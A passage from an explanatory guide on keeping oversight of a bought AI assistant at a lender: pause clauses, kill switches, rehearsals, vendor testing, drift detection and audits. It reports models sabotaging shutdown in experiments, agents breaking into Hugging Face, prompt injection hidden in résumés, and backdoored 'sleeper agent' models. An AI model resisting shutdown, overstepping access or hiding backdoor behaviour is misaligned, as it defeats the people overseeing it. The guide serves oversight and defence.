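3. Within four hours, the vendor will send the lender a list of every message from the previous seven days, with its text, time, recipient and model version. It will delete nothing until the lender agrees.
4. A pause does not breach the contract. The lender pays the normal fee for the first two days and nothing after that. If the vendor or one of its suppliers caused the problem, the lender pays nothing from the start.
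5. The vendor will restart the assistant only when the lender asks in writing.
6. If a pause lasts longer than 30 days, the lender may end the contract without paying for the remaining term.
7. If the vendor pauses the assistant itself, or one of its suppliers does, it will phone the lender at once and explain what it knows.

The first two points matter most. A vendor might reasonably ask for a code word or a callback, so that an impostor can't shut the assistant down. It shouldn't ask for proof of a fault, because on the day of the silent change the lender's staff could offer only a handful of wrong balances.

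### What a small buyer can obtain

Large customers get better terms. The US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement on 30 April 2026. Under it, OpenAI may no longer suspend the whole service just because the customer has broken the agreement. If OpenAI discontinues a service, it owes a refund for the unused part. The unpaid minimum also no longer falls due when the contract ends. But even the US government accepted the five-day window after a reduced service, and the agreement still doesn't guarantee accurate output.

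A lender with a €10,000 monthly bill won't get a model developer to change its contract. It has a better chance with the vendor of the finished product, particularly a young company that wants a bank or lender among its customers. Special terms usually go into the order form. Salesforce's agreement, for example, lets the order form override its rules on fees. Template clauses save legal costs and make a request look less unusual. The EU's templates were written for public bodies, but *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, describes them as an emerging standard for private contracts too. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a light version for systems that aren't high-risk, which would suit the assistant better.

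It probably makes sense to ask first for a phone number that somebody answers at night, a copy of each change notice and a daily export of the logs. These cost the vendor much less than unlimited liability and do more to shorten an incident. A small buyer can also choose a monthly contract over a discounted two-year one, paying the higher price partly for the ability to leave.

A buyer does not always need the contract to give it the power to halt. If the vendor's product only drafts messages and the lender's own software sends them, the lender can stop every message without anyone's permission. It would still need the contract for change notices and logs.

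If the vendor insists on sending the messages, won't promise to stop them on request and won't allow tests, the lender should decline to buy. It might give up real savings by refusing, and a competitor may accept the same terms and never regret it. But if the lender signed, it would be answerable to its customers for a system it couldn't check, and its head of collections could only ask for a halt and hope that the vendor agreed.

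## Turning the system off: the switches and what keeps running

If the vendor accepts the lender's suspension clause, the head of collections can stop the assistant with a phone call. The lender also has narrower switches, some of which are quicker. The times in this table are rough estimates for a working day, and each company has to measure its own.

| Switch, from narrowest to widest | Who normally holds it | How fast it acts | What it leaves running |
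|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the feature from staff | Business owner or IT | Minutes, longer on devices that are offline | Anything the system does without staff |
| Require human approval | Business owner, if the product has the setting | Minutes, once checkers are ready | The model, and any errors the checkers miss |
| Lower the volume | Business owner or IT | Minutes | The same share of errors in fewer messages |
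| Cut the connection to the model | Whoever runs the software that calls it | Seconds to minutes | Messages already written, scheduled jobs |
| Revoke the system's credentials | IT or security | Minutes, sometimes an hour | Work that uses other credentials, data the vendor already holds |
| Disable it in the vendor's console | The account's administrator | Minutes | Other departments' accounts, perhaps the queue |
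| Ask the vendor to stop it | Whoever the contract names | From 15 minutes to the next working day | Messages already sent, copies bought elsewhere |

A credential is a password or digital key that lets software into another system. The console is the web page where a customer manages the vendor's product.

### Slowing the system down

Hiding a feature works if the feature does nothing until an employee clicks on it. The lender's assistant writes to customers by itself, so if IT hid its screen, the messages would keep going out and the staff could no longer read them.

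Human approval is slow. If an employee needs a minute to check a message against the customer's account, checking 1,000 messages an hour would take about 17 employees. With three employees, the lender could send 180 an hour. Employees will also miss some errors. Perez describes automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. An employee who finds that 95 of every 100 messages are good may soon start approving them without reading them.

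Sending fewer messages needs no extra staff. At 200 messages an hour, an error rate of 5% produces 10 wrong messages an hour, the same as on a normal day. But most customers have to wait for their messages, so this is mainly useful for limiting the damage while people decide what to do.

### Cutting the system off

Because the lender bought a finished product, only the vendor can cut the connection to the model. The lender can cut its own data feed, but it needs to know what the assistant does without fresh data. If the assistant keeps writing messages based on yesterday's balances, cutting the feed produces more wrong messages.

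Revoking credentials shuts the assistant out of the lender's systems, whatever the vendor does. Some systems issue temporary passes that stay valid until they expire, so the lockout can be delayed. The assistant should also have its own credentials, because if it shares an account with the collections department, IT can't lock it out without locking out the staff too.

The console may show the assistant as "off" when it starts no new conversations but still finishes the current ones and sends everything in its queue. The vendor can stop more than anyone at the lender can, because it controls the queue and the program that calls the model. But it may not know that the lender's marketing department bought the same product under another account.

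### What a halt leaves behind

If the vendor's software writes the day's messages in the morning and sends them in batches, cutting off the model at noon won't stop the afternoon's batches. A scheduled job may start the assistant again overnight. Software that retries failed requests can also queue them during a pause and send them all when somebody restores the connection.

Half-finished transactions need more care. Suppose a customer accepts a repayment plan the assistant offered, but someone pauses the assistant before it records the plan in the lender's accounts. The customer pays the agreed amount, and the lender charges a late fee. Somebody has to find these transactions and complete or cancel each one.

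Chemical engineers face a similar problem, since cutting the power to a running reaction can cause an explosion. Perez explains that they therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. The lender could sensibly stop outgoing messages first, since a message can't be recalled once a customer has read it. It would then stop the program that writes them, save the logs and deal with unfinished cases.

### AI features in office software

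A company can often turn off only part of the AI in its ordinary office software. An administrator can hide a button, take away an employee's licence or block one supplier's models. But a feature removed from the desktop program may still appear in the browser or phone version, and summaries it wrote earlier stay in the company's files. Employees can also paste company documents into a chatbot through a personal account.

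Some switches cover too little or too much. For example, turning off OpenAI's models in Microsoft's settings leaves the copies in Microsoft's own cloud available, while turning off Anthropic's models also disables some features. A company could halt the system completely only by giving up the office software, which hardly any company would do because of one AI feature.

A company should therefore list what each setting turns off and test that it works. The fault that let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails shows that a restriction can fail while the settings look correct. An administrator could label an invented email as confidential and ask the assistant about it every week. The company can also ask its vendor how long a change takes to reach every device. In its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, which Perez reviewed, Microsoft tells its developers to document how long this takes when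 a feature is turned off.

### Why agents are harder to stop

Suppose the vendor turns the assistant into an agent that can also change payment dates, issue refunds and book calls. It now has credentials for the email system, the accounts, the payment service and the calendar. If IT revokes only the email credential, the agent can still issue refunds, and it may try to reach customers another way, such as through a calendar invitation. Stopping the agent mid-task could leave a refund paid but not recorded.

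Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools and services, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. A deployer typically controls the connections and sometimes the program's server. Stopping the agent at any one of the six places can leave work running elsewhere.

The connections are a good place to stop an agent because a model can't act by itself. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to an email account carries it out. Closing the account makes the request fail, whatever the model writes next.

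Telling the agent to stop is much less reliable, as Jason Lemkin's failed freeze showed. In experiments that Perez cites, Schlatter and colleagues ran 13 models through more than 100,000 trials in which a shutdown would have prevented them from finishing a task. Some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow it. Most resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions meant to take priority over a user's messages.

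The researchers designed those trials to provoke resistance. In a test based on realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest of the kinds of misbehaviour tested. An agent that stops whenever anyone tells it to is also unsafe. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

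In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Hugging Face could not instruct the agents and did not know whose they were, but it detected the intrusion and stopped it by defending its own systems. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote in a post on X on 10 October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He said companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders, who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, and should keep the controls on a model's access outside the model itself. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) adds that he told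 deployers not to rely only on model makers' assurances.

His advice suits a buyer because it doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals. But a company can follow it fully only if it runs the agent's program or controls all the accounts the agent uses. The lender's vendor runs the program, so the lender can close its own accounts to the agent but needs the vendor to stop anything the agent does elsewhere. The lender also needs a plan for tasks left unfinished when the agent is stopped.

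Some controls stop an agent without anyone having to notice a problem. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested a hard stop with a limit on the number of steps, a spending ceiling, a pause that waits for human approval, and a breaker for agents stuck in a loop. He recommends that these controls "fail closed", meaning that the agent stops if the control breaks. This is safer but causes more unnecessary halts. A spending ceiling would limit the damage from mistaken refunds, but it wouldn't stop an agent from sending customers wrong balances, because those cost no more to send than correct ones.

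### Kill switches for sale

Several software companies now sell a "kill switch" for agents. In July 2026, ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, said his company had one that stops agents that go rogue (Moore, 2026, *'We have a kill switch that stops AI agents that go rogue'*). By September, ServiceNow was describing a graduated response that depends on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business process it supports (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*). This is more useful because a company may want to stop an agent from issuing refunds but let it keep answering questions.

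In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike released a kill switch for AI agents. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that it can block an agent's access to its models through a gateway, a checkpoint for requests to AI models. CrowdStrike was still developing the controls for devices, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the switch as quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. That is less than "the ultimate human control over AI agents" the company promised, as quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026). The switch would probably not stop the lender's assistant, because the vendor calls the model from its own computers and those requests never pass through the lender's gateway.

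MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the agent's credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes the company's claim that the "kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". That may be true of the credentials the product manages, but a buyer should ask about any it doesn't manage, such as a key that an engineer pasted into a script.

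A buyer can test these claims by giving an agent a long task that involves several systems in a test account, using the switch halfway through, and then checking every system for changes made after that point. The test is worthwhile because most developers disclose almost nothing about oversight or stop features, according to a review of 30 deployed agents that Perez cites.

Attackers can also target a central switch. In 2017, investigators found malicious software designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, the devices meant to shut the plant down safely. Access to a switch that can halt every agent in a company therefore needs at least as much protection as access to the agents.

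### What a slow halt costs

The harm from a faulty system depends on how many errors it makes and how long it keeps running:

wrong messages = wrong messages per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to switch off)

At the 5% error rate that follows the silent change, the lender's assistant sends 50 wrong messages an hour. Suppose the head of collections notices at closing time, after ten hours. The assistant starts again the next morning and runs while she, IT and the vendor spend four hours discussing what to do. Switching it off takes another half hour. By then it has sent 50 × 14.5, or 725, wrong messages. About 145 of them would have gone out anyway at the normal error rate of 1%.

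| What the lender improves | Notice | Decide | Switch off | Wrong messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 hours | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 725 |
| A faster switch | 10 hours | 4 hours | Immediate | 700 |
| A faster decision | 10 hours | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | About 538 |
| Earlier notice | 2 hours | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 325 |
| Earlier notice and a faster decision | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | About 138 |

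Even a perfect switch would spare only 25 customers, while noticing the fault eight hours earlier, perhaps through a statistical alarm, would spare 400. The lender should therefore not spend most of its budget on a faster switch. A faster switch may matter more for an agent that moves money, which could empty an account in half an hour.

The lender can also reduce the harm while people are still deciding. If it limits the assistant to 200 messages an hour from the morning start, the remaining four and a half hours produce 45 wrong messages instead of 225. The total falls to 545, almost as low as with a 15-minute decision. The assistant is idle overnight, so if the lender could decide and switch it off before morning, the total would be 500.

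Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has required its staff to pause suspicious activity by its agents unless staff can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. If the lender adopted that rule and made no other improvement, it would send 550 wrong messages.

The formula leaves out whatever keeps running after the assistant is switched off. If the vendor's queue still holds 2,000 messages and nobody clears it, another 100 customers will get wrong information, four times as many as during the half hour it took to switch the assistant off. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, although a customer who pays too much suffers more than one who spots the mistake.

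### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital lost money much faster, and *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why. It comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated that program.

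When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept trading after it had filled them. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight could have noticed earlier. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the old program. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. But their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or send automatic warnings.

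Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders to those servers then activated the old program there too, which made the problem worse.

The lender could make the same mistake by restoring an earlier version of its assistant before anyone understands the fault. Disconnecting the assistant first is usually safer. Knight could read all of its own code, yet its technicians did not find the cause in time. A buyer with black-box access has even less reason to keep a system running while it looks for the cause.

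Knight also had a control that automatically shut down some of another group's trading strategies when they passed a loss limit, but the firm had not connected any such limit to the system that failed. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

### Rehearsing a halt

A careless rehearsal can cause harm. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend. On Monday one of its trading desks was still using the test data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC.

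The lender should therefore begin with a separate test account and invented customers whose phone numbers and email addresses belong to its own staff. It could put a wrong balance into one record and time how long a colleague who doesn't know about the exercise takes to report it. Later it should pause the real assistant briefly at a quiet time, because a test account may not have the same queues and scheduled jobs. The lender should tell the vendor that rehearsals will take place, but not always when, or it will learn only how quickly the vendor responds when it expects a call.

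A first rehearsal might go like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The assistant sends the first wrong balance |
| 10:40 | An employee reports it |
| 10:55 | The deputy head of collections orders a pause |
| 11:05 | IT revokes the credentials, and the console shows the assistant as off |
| 11:25 | The last message from the vendor's queue reaches a test phone |

The lender should measure switch-off time from the order to the last message that reaches a customer. IT might record ten minutes when the test phones show that it took thirty. At 50 wrong messages an hour, the system would have misinformed about 71 customers in the 85 minutes from the first error to the last message.

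The lender should also record who gave the order, which switch they used, which account it required, and what was still running afterwards. It should time how long the vendor takes to send the list of affected customers, then check that list against the messages on the test phones. The next morning, somebody needs to confirm that no overnight job has restarted the assistant and that the test data is gone. The lender can then restart the assistant with a small batch, in case a backlog has built up.

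A message that arrives after the console shows the assistant as off is an obvious failure. Other failures are easier to miss. IT may be unable to find the right credential, the only administrator may be on holiday, or the deputy may phone her boss for permission to order a pause when she already has the authority. The lender should also count it as a failure if the exercise succeeds only because one experienced engineer remembers an undocumented step.

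Practice may also make people more ready to act. After the fatal accident near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind passengers to use the emergency buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. That was far quicker than in February, though one later accident can't prove that the campaign worked.

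The lender should repeat the rehearsal whenever the vendor changes the product or someone who controls one of the switches leaves. The lender will normally close that person's account, which may also remove the permission to turn off the assistant.

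## What a buyer can learn about a model it cannot inspect

If the lender noticed the assistant's fault after two hours instead of ten, 400 fewer customers would get a wrong message. The lender can't look inside the model, so it relies on the vendor's disclosures, its own tests and records, and reports from customers and staff.

### What vendors disclose

The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet, which the lender could attach to its contract, has 23 open questions for vendors about their product. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed nine people at vendors and ten at public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed.

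Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks for that. But 21 reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a performance measure without giving a number. Others gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but did not describe the test. None had tested its product on a public dataset, so buyers couldn't compare the results. Twenty-two vendors disclosed little or nothing about training data.

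The interviews suggest two reasons. Vendors feared that competitors would see the answers, since anything they send to an American public agency may become public. Many had built their product on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. A private buyer can offer to keep the answers confidential, which may help with the first problem but not the second. The fact sheets were voluntary and written for public bodies, so the study doesn't show what vendors tell a paying customer in private.

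Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using a fact sheet as a conversation starter rather than a technical evaluation. If the lender's vendor claims 90% accuracy, the lender can ask how many messages the vendor tested, what counted as an error, and which model version wrote the messages. A vendor that can't answer probably doesn't know how accurate its product is.

### Testing before signing

The lender can learn more by trying the product on its own cases. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) show in *Can AI Judge You?* why the lender should test the whole product and not just the model. They gave four language models 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with each résumé's qualifications planned in advance, and asked for the judgement in six ways, including a yes or no, a score, and a choice between two candidates.

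How the researchers asked the question affected the results. Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. When a model chose between two résumés, its choice depended partly on which came first. The researchers also hid instructions to the model in some résumés. These attacks succeeded up to about 96% of the time, but less than 6% of the time once the system clearly separated the résumé's text from the employer's rules. A buyer that tested the same model in a different set-up from its product's could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the product.

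Before signing, the lender could run 500 past cases through the assistant and check each message against the correct balance. The cases should include difficult ones, such as customers with two loans or a payment that arrived the day before. The lender also needs the vendor's assurance that it will receive the same version it tested. Even then, the results apply only until the product or the lender's customers change.

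### How Michigan tested its sepsis alerts

Hospitals have done the most thorough public testing of a bought model. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which sells a proprietary model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before independent researchers tested it properly.

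Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores with what happened to the university hospital's own patients. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covers 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those stays.

Such a model is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

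At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709 (67%). About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Under other alert rules, they would have to examine 15 or 109 patients per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Of the patients the model caught, 183 had not received antibiotics in time.

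According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers took a hypothetical approach and did not tune the model to the hospital. Epic also argued that the model might have helped those 183 patients. That is a fair point, since an alert that saves a life can justify several false ones, but the hospital would have had to find those patients among nearly 7,000 flagged stays.

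Much of the gap between the two results comes from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic relied on hospitals' billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US health authorities' and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

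A later University of Michigan study shows that a good result can be misleading (*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but did no better than chance when the researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The model may have been picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests they ordered.

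Michigan's researchers needed the scores and the patients' records, but not Epic's code. Their method, outcomes analysis, is one that American bank regulators recommend for vendors' models. The lender could use it for its loan scorer, though it will never learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. For the assistant, the lender most needs to know whether each balance was right, which it can check against its own accounts.

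### Why the hospital paused the alerts

Michigan had already paused the alerts once, more than a year before the researchers published their results. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported far too many sepsis alerts. The hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by Singh, ordered the pause. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the false alerts to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. A fever had become a much weaker sign of bacterial sepsis because so many patients had COVID-19.

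Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' impression against alert counts from 24 hospitals, including Michigan's. Daily alerts across the hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

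The study did not measure whether the alerts were right. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been justified. But nurses have limited time, and they found the number of alerts "untenable", Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The committee could therefore defend its pause without knowing how accurate the model was.

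Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report problems, and to acknowledge each report. They also list changes to watch for in technology, patients and people's behaviour. The lender could keep a similar list. Even if the vendor's model stays the same, the lender's assistant might start making mistakes after an update to the accounts software, after the lender buys a batch of loans from another company, or after its staff begin recording payments differently.

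Complaints are a weaker signal for the lender than they were for the hospital. Nurses saw every alert and knew when a patient looked well, but many customers won't realise that a balance is wrong. If 2% of those who get a wrong message complained, the lender would receive about two complaints from a normal day's messages and ten from those sent on the day of the silent change, some of them days later. Customers who struggle with the language may complain less, so a low number of complaints doesn't prove that the messages are right.

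### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four American health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. The new version did better than the original at all four, but its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 in Cleveland. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. Hospitals would have to manage or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

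Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. For nearly six months in 2024, the model scored patients but clinicians did not see the scores. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) then checked the scores from 198,494 visits and stays against three accepted definitions of sepsis. The same scores had an AUC of 0.85 under one definition and 0.94 under another. A silent test like this is the best check a buyer can make before relying on a product, because it uses real cases and the product's errors affect no one.

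A silent test at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, shows that a model's measured accuracy also depends on the method of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 using one peak score for each stay, as many studies do, and 0.62 judging each prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. There were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

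| Where | Version | Visits and stays | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | Original | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | Revised, tuned locally | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | Revised, trained locally | 198,494 | 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition | 11% at one threshold |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | Revised, not tuned | 31,951 | 0.86 per stay, 0.62 per prediction | 14.5% per stay, 4% per prediction |

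The studies used different definitions and thresholds, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, a hospital that relied on someone else's result could be badly wrong about its own patients.

A buyer that finds a fault in a model doesn't always stop using it. Wong and colleagues report that all four health systems used the original model for their alerts until they switched to the new one, which Michigan did in November 2024. So Michigan had gone back to a model that its own researchers had found to be poor. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model. A hospital with no better option may prefer poor alerts to none.

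### Noticing a silent change

Murphy (2026) reports in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* that IT leaders advise companies to retest when models change. A company can follow that advice only if it knows about the change. Otherwise it has to run the same test regularly and compare the results.

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers even if nobody has changed anything. Because one unusual answer proves little, a buyer needs to ask the same question many times and compare the distribution of answers over time. Suppose the lender asks the assistant 100 times each day whether an invented customer qualifies for a payment holiday. If it gets 70 yeses on Monday and 65 on Tuesday, the difference could easily be chance. If it gets only 40 on Wednesday, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because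 it would produce a gap that large from Monday's result less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this idea into a general test in *Model Equality Testing*. They compared answers from companies that host Meta's open Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. With an average of ten answers per question, the test typically detected 77% of the alterations they tried, such as compressing the model to save money. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 services they checked differed from Meta's original. Such differences aren't necessarily harmful, but they mean that some customers weren't using the published model they thought they were.

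A more sensitive method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which some services reveal. The study that found 37 suspected changes among 189 hosted models requested one word at a time and tracked those probabilities. This was cheap enough to do every hour and could detect even a tiny amount of extra training. But the buyer of a finished product seldom sees the probabilities. If the model is closed, the buyer also has no published original for comparison and must use its own saved answers as the baseline.

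A fixed test can also mislead. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from about 98% to 2% in three months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The older version had nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always "not prime", so neither could really tell which numbers were prime. The score fell because the model's usual answer had changed, although its ability had hardly changed.

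The 50 invented cases in the lender's morning test should therefore include customers who qualify for a repayment plan and customers who don't. The lender should also add new cases occasionally, since the vendor may start tuning its product to the old ones. If the answers change, the lender should look more closely at the real messages, because the test doesn't show whether those messages have got worse.

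### Checking 200 messages a day

To find out, the lender can check a random sample of the messages the assistant sends. Suppose it checks 200 of the day's 10,000 messages. It would expect two errors at the normal error rate of 1% and ten at 5%, so it needs an alarm level between two and ten.

If each message is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k errors among 200 messages is:

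P(k) = C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k)

C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of 200. The chance of an alarm is the sum of the probabilities for every k at or above the alarm level.

| Alarm at | False alarm on a normal day (1% wrong) | Alarm after a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 errors | 14.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 errors | 5.2% | 97.4% |
| 6 errors | 1.6% | 93.8% |
| 8 errors | 0.1% | 78.7% |

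Six errors is a sensible level. With it, the lender gets a false alarm about once every two months and catches the rise to 5% on about 94% of days. If it misses the rise on the first day, it will almost certainly catch it on the second.

The lender should start checking in the morning instead of at closing time. Two employees, taking about a minute per message, could together check 100 messages an hour and finish the sample in two hours. By then the faulty assistant would have sent about 100 wrong messages. They would often find the sixth error sooner, after 120 messages on average.

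This calculation assumes the employees spot every error. If they miss half of them, the chance of an alarm falls from 94% to about 38%. If the lender receives a copy of every message, a simple program can check the balances in all 10,000 against the customers' accounts. The employees can then concentrate on errors that a program would miss, such as a misleading description of a repayment plan.

Small changes are much harder to detect. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the daily alarm sounds on only 21% of days. The lender could instead count errors over a week, when it would normally expect 14 among 1,400 messages. An alarm set at 23 errors would catch a doubling about 85% of the time, and its risk of a false alarm each week would be about the same as the daily alarm's risk each day. But the assistant would send 100 extra wrong messages a day while the lender waited for the weekly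 count.

### When a small group gets the errors

Suppose 5% of the lender's messages are in Polish, including about ten of the 200 in the sample. An unannounced change to the model raises the error rate in Polish from 1% to 20% and doesn't affect the other languages. Polish-speaking customers now get 100 wrong messages a day instead of five.

The overall error rate rises only to about 2%, and the alarm sounds on 19% of days. On most days the lender would conclude that nothing was wrong, even though one in five Polish messages contained an error. If the error rate in Polish rose to 5% instead, all ten Polish messages in the sample would be correct on about 60% of days.

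The ten Polish messages are too few, even when looked at separately, so the lender has to check more. If it checked 60 a day and set the alarm at three errors, it would get a false alarm on about 2% of days. It would almost always catch a rise in the error rate to 20%, but would catch a rise to 5% only 58% of the time. The extra checking would take somebody who reads Polish an hour a day.

The lender can't do this for every combination of language, age, type of loan and payment history, so it has to choose the groups that would suffer most from an error or are least likely to complain. Checking many groups at once also leads to frequent false alarms. With 20 separate alarms, each with a 2% chance of sounding on a normal day, at least one would sound on about a third of normal days.

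### Bringing in an outside assessor

According to Kuehnert and colleagues, buyers often rely on certifications such as SOC 2 or ISO. These are a rough guide to how a vendor runs its business, but they don't show whether its assistant gets balances right.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, have designed a fuller assessment for independent experts. It has four parts:

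- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life
- interview questions for everyone from executives to the people the system affects
- a grid for grading both the way people built the system and the results, on four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading"
- a template for the final report

The trials covered a private company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and involved interviews with eleven people in all. Six experts also gave their opinions. The trials exposed real problems. The document tool's managers had wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and a designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". The company never put the tool into use.

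But the researchers collected no data on how well either system performed, so they tested only half of their method. The trials don't show whether an assessor would have found the Polish errors. Two of the researchers ran the trials themselves, and the experts judged the method from a ten-minute presentation and discussion. The experts said it would need changes for companies that use somebody else's model.

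One expert, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment. The lender's vendor may also refuse. If it does, the assessor can still interview the lender's staff and test the messages, but may have to give the first of the method's four overall grades, which means the assessor had too little access to judge the system. That grade would still be useful to the lender before it signs. Several customers of the same vendor might also share the cost of an assessment and have a better chance of getting access by asking together.

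### What tests from outside miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest objections to testing a model from outside. It argues that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss rare failures, can't examine the parts of a system separately, and learns little about why it fails. An auditor with access to the model's internals can search for harmful behaviour much more efficiently. The paper also argues that auditors should see documents and data from the model's development.

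Some failures are hard to find because they have a hidden trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. A buyer could have tested such a model thousands of times in 2023 and found nothing wrong.

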